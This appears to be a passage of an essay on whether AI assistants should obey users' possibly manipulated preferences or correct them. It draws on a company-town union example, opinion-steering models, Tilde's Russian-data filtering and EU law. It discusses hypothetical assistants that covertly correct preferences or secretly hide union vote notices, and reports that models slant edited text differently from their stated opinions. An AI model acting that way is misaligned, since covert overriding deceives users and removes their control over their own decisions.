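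The direction of the mistakes matters as well as their number. If half of a thousand towns had a dominant company and the other half a dominant union, the opinions they implanted would push in opposite directions, and the effects on a national vote would partly cancel. An assistant that wrongly treated distrust of unions as a sign of manipulation would push all thousand towns the same way.

A test for manipulation would also become less reliable as its use spread to groups in which implanted views are rarer. Suppose it detects 80% of implanted views and wrongly flags 20% of the others. In the company town, 300 of 1,000 union opponents have an implanted view. The test correctly flags 240 of them and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700. A developer then gives the same test to 10 million people, only 5% of whom have an implanted view. It flags 400,000 people correctly and 1.9 million wrongly,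 so the share of flags that are mistaken rises from 37% to 83%.

Let p be the probability that a want is implanted, S the cost of serving it if it is, and C the cost of correcting it if it is not. Correction is worthwhile only if pS is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (S + C)

If a wrong correction is four times as bad as serving an implanted want, the assistant should be more than 80% sure that a want was implanted before correcting it. The comparison with newcomers gave a probability of at most 30% for a typical opponent in the company town. But the harm of a wrong correction depends on what the correction is. Telling a worker the true cost of dues takes only a few seconds of her time if she already knows it. If a wrong correction is only a twentieth as bad as serving an implanted want, a probability of 5% is enough. Weak evidence can therefore justify telling her a fact, but not hiding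 something from her or overriding her stated preference.

This argument understates the harm that obedience can do. An assistant that filters out every invitation may prolong the newspaper's influence, and it too repeats its behaviour across millions of users, so S can be large. The argument is also weaker where one government has already shaped nearly everybody, because the existing influence is as uniform as that of an assistant that corrected preferences would be. Yet the government of such a country, like the Nazis in Germany in 1938, would probably decide which opinions counted as manipulated. In the company town, a plant manager who controlled the setting might tell the assistant that anyone who wanted a union had fallen for the organisers' propaganda.

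### Steering that nobody can avoid

Defenders of correction reply that assistants influence people even when they don't try to correct preferences. Somebody has to choose how an assistant ranks its results, what it does by default and what text it learns from. Even the obedient assistant has to put the declined invitations somewhere, and whether it puts them in the worker's inbox or in a folder she never opens affects whether she is likely to see them.

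The mathematical model in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* shows how such influence can grow. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When an AI edits a post expressing opinion x, readers instead see

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral and m is how much of the writer's own opinion survives. A perfectly neutral editor would have an m of 1. Each reader then forms a new opinion, giving weight λ to her original one and the rest to the edited posts of people she follows.

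Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, ν is 0.7, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.2 (all invented values). A single edit moves a post to 0.52, but as edited posts circulate, the group settles at about 0.56, a shift nearly three times as large. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone in the network listens to.

Developers may not know which way they are steering. Tsirtsis and colleagues also compared the opinions models gave when asked directly with the slant of their edits, and found only a moderate correlation. The models gave favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but tended to edit posts against it. A developer who checked only a model's stated opinions could miss how it slants other people's writing.

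So obedience is not neutral, and anyone who defends it needs another argument, such as preference autonomy. But that doesn't make all steering equally acceptable. A waiter has to list the dishes in some order, which may affect what people choose, but this doesn't entitle him to bring fish to someone who asked for steak. June can change a default setting if she knows about it, whereas a correction depends on a judgement about her in particular and overrides her instruction.

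Choices about training data are harder to classify. They single out no user and contradict no instruction, but users cannot see or change them.

### Filtering Russian text in TildeOpen

One developer has openly made such a choice because of how a government shapes opinion. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a language model for 34 European languages that the Latvian company Tilde trained and released for anyone to download. They filtered its Russian training text more strictly than the rest, and they believe nobody had done this before.

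Most Russian text on the web comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war in Ukraine has been a crime since March 2022, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A law of December 2022 also effectively criminalises public statements about LGBT rights that depart from the state's position. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that legal suppression, rather than agreement among Russians, makes Russian text on these subjects one-sided. They also cite investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into AI training data than to reach human readers. In an audit of ten leading chatbots, about a third of the answers repeated the network's false claims.

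They first removed websites on public and custom blacklists, including outlets whose distribution the EU has banned. They regard this step as a legal duty. The remaining Russian text contained a good deal of propaganda, which fits Waight and colleagues' finding that most state-coordinated wording in Chinese had spread beyond official sites. So they sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters, using a statistical method that groups documents by their words, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

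The reasons for filtering are good, but the method is crude. It removes documents by subject, so an émigré's essay against the war could disappear along with a ministry's defence of it, as could a teenager's forum question about how to come out to her parents. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, and give forums as an example. Their blacklists targeted known sources of propaganda, but the subject filter removed some of the Russian dissent whose suppression was the reason for filtering.

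Nobody knows whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test systematically for political bias, and they warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. Training took about 1.5 million hours of graphics-processor time, which was too much to repeat without the filter for comparison. They say the other languages did not need such treatment because people who write in them can express a range of views on these subjects. That is debatable for Turkish, one of the 34 languages.

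A Russian speaker in Riga who objects can at least find out what Tilde did and why, which is more than most developers offer. The main web collections are public, so a researcher could roughly repeat the clustering and read what it discards. Developers can also download the model and train it further on the missing subjects. But an ordinary user can do neither, and few organisations could afford to train the unfiltered version, so in practice Tilde and whoever can persuade it decide what to filter out.

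Applying the same rule to every country would help to show whether Tilde's filter is principled. The EU bans several Russian state outlets, and a developer in Moscow could cite this as a reason to delete European writing about the war. The two cases differ because Europeans can argue publicly for either side without going to prison. If that difference justifies Tilde's filter, the same filter should apply to any language whose writers face prison for disagreeing, including in countries friendly to Latvia.

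### Between obeying and overriding

An assistant that deals with one person at a time has gentler options than deleting a subject. Suppose the woman in the company town asks her assistant to decline all union invitations, and the assistant doesn't know whether she is more like June or Pat.

The assistant could tell June who pays for what she reads. When she opens an article about a strike, it would note above the text that her employer owns the paper. This would hardly burden her, but it may also achieve little. In the writing experiment published in Science Advances, telling people about an AI's bias did not reduce its effect, and June already knows how the owner chose his stories. Labels can also lead people to discount true reports, such as the company's own warning about a chemical leak. To treat both sides fairly, the assistant would also have to label the union's website and tell her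 who made the assistant.

The assistant could offer her the strongest case for the union once, before it sets up the filter. This would take a few minutes of her time if she has already heard the case, and would otherwise give her something her newspaper kept from her. But chatbots are better persuaders than champion debaters, so a developer who lets one argue without limits does much more than inform her. Most of the effect in those experiments had faded some months later, but a company or a union needs it to last only until the ballot. The assistant should ask whether she wants to hear the case, keep it short, use claims she can check and stop when she says so. It should make the same offer to the manager who wants to block the union.

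Asking Ellen again later makes most sense when her options have widened. She may have refused invitations because organisers lost their jobs, and a new law or a recognised union at her plant would change that. Her hopes faded after three failed union drives, so a question at that point might matter more to her than any argument today. But asking again can become nagging, and a monthly reminder that unions exist would amount to campaigning for them. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a wider option.

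The assistant can also avoid steps that she couldn't undo. It can decline an invitation without asking the union never to write again, and keep the message for a year instead of deleting it. But a saved message about a recognition vote is useless if she finds it after the vote, so the assistant should tell her the date. A folder of union mail on a work phone could also get her into trouble if her manager found it, so she needs to be able to delete it.

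Finally, she could choose among assistants from different makers, some more willing than others to question her instructions. A wrong correction by one maker would then affect only that maker's users. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies leaned in similar directions, so switching brands may do little to change how users are influenced. People may also pick the assistant that flatters their existing views. June might well choose the one her newspaper recommends, and a worker with company software may have no choice at all.

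| Response | AI that serves wants serves whoever shaped them | Serve preferences as expressed | Correct manipulated preferences first | Aim at interests or agreed norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say who funds a source | Yes | If she asks | Yes | Yes, if it covers every source |
| Offer the opposing case once | Yes | Only to correct a known false belief | Yes, unless she has heard it | Yes, if those affected agreed to the rule |
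| Ask again when options widen | Yes | If she agreed beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid irreversible steps | Yes | Yes, unless she confirms them | Yes | Yes |
| Let her choose the assistant | Yes, but not enough | Yes | Yes, but not enough | Yes, with minimum rules for all |

Avoiding irreversible steps is the easiest response to agree on, because nobody has to decide whether June's preference is authentic. People who think AI should serve preferences as expressed object most to the unsolicited argument, because it treats her instruction as a reason to question her. All five responses leave the decision with her, so none involves the impersonation Berlin described. They also leave her free to go on disliking unions because of a newspaper, and anyone who finds that intolerable will want to go further.

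### European law on manipulation

If the town were in the European Union, the law would already forbid some kinds of manipulation by AI. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or subliminal ones "beyond a person's consciousness". The ban applies if a technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm.

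The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It covers organisations that use a system as well as those that make it. The European Commission's guidelines explain how to apply the ban, but they are non-binding, according to the law firm Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on severity, scale, cumulative effects, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the people are. A company can violate the ban without intending to manipulate anyone, but open persuasion with accurate information is lawful.

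Suppose the plant's assistant secretly hides notices of a recognition vote. This looks deceptive, and the plant is responsible as the user of the system. But a worker who complained would have to show that the hidden notices changed what she did and that significant harm was at least likely. If the union would have won her another euro an hour, she might be losing about €2,000 a year. A court might consider that loss significant, or it might find the link between one missed notice and her pay too uncertain.

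The harm condition could also allow covert correction. An assistant that secretly showed June a year of warm stories about unions would be manipulating her, but if she joined one and earned more, significant harm would be hard to identify. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that manipulation may be acceptable under the Act when no such harm results. Berlin would object to the deception whether or not she benefited.

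The EU's publicised enforcement has so far mainly concerned other problems. Makers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation among the risks of large-scale harm, and the EU has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That duty comes closest to covering a mistaken correction repeated across millions of users. But the EU AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August, concerned safety, security, transparency and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. People who suspect a breach can use an official complaint tool, and whistleblowers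 have a separate one, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a user's personal data. The worker could switch off recommendations based on her history, but she would have to want to. She might then see whatever is most popular in her area, which in the company town could be the company's newspaper. The option would not help her with an email assistant.

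Neither law directly addresses small, unannounced shifts in what people write and read, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*. The laws also don't specify what an assistant should do about an opinion that a newspaper implanted before the assistant existed. If June asks her assistant to turn down every invitation and it does so openly, it deceives nobody, and both laws allow it to continue for the rest of her working life.
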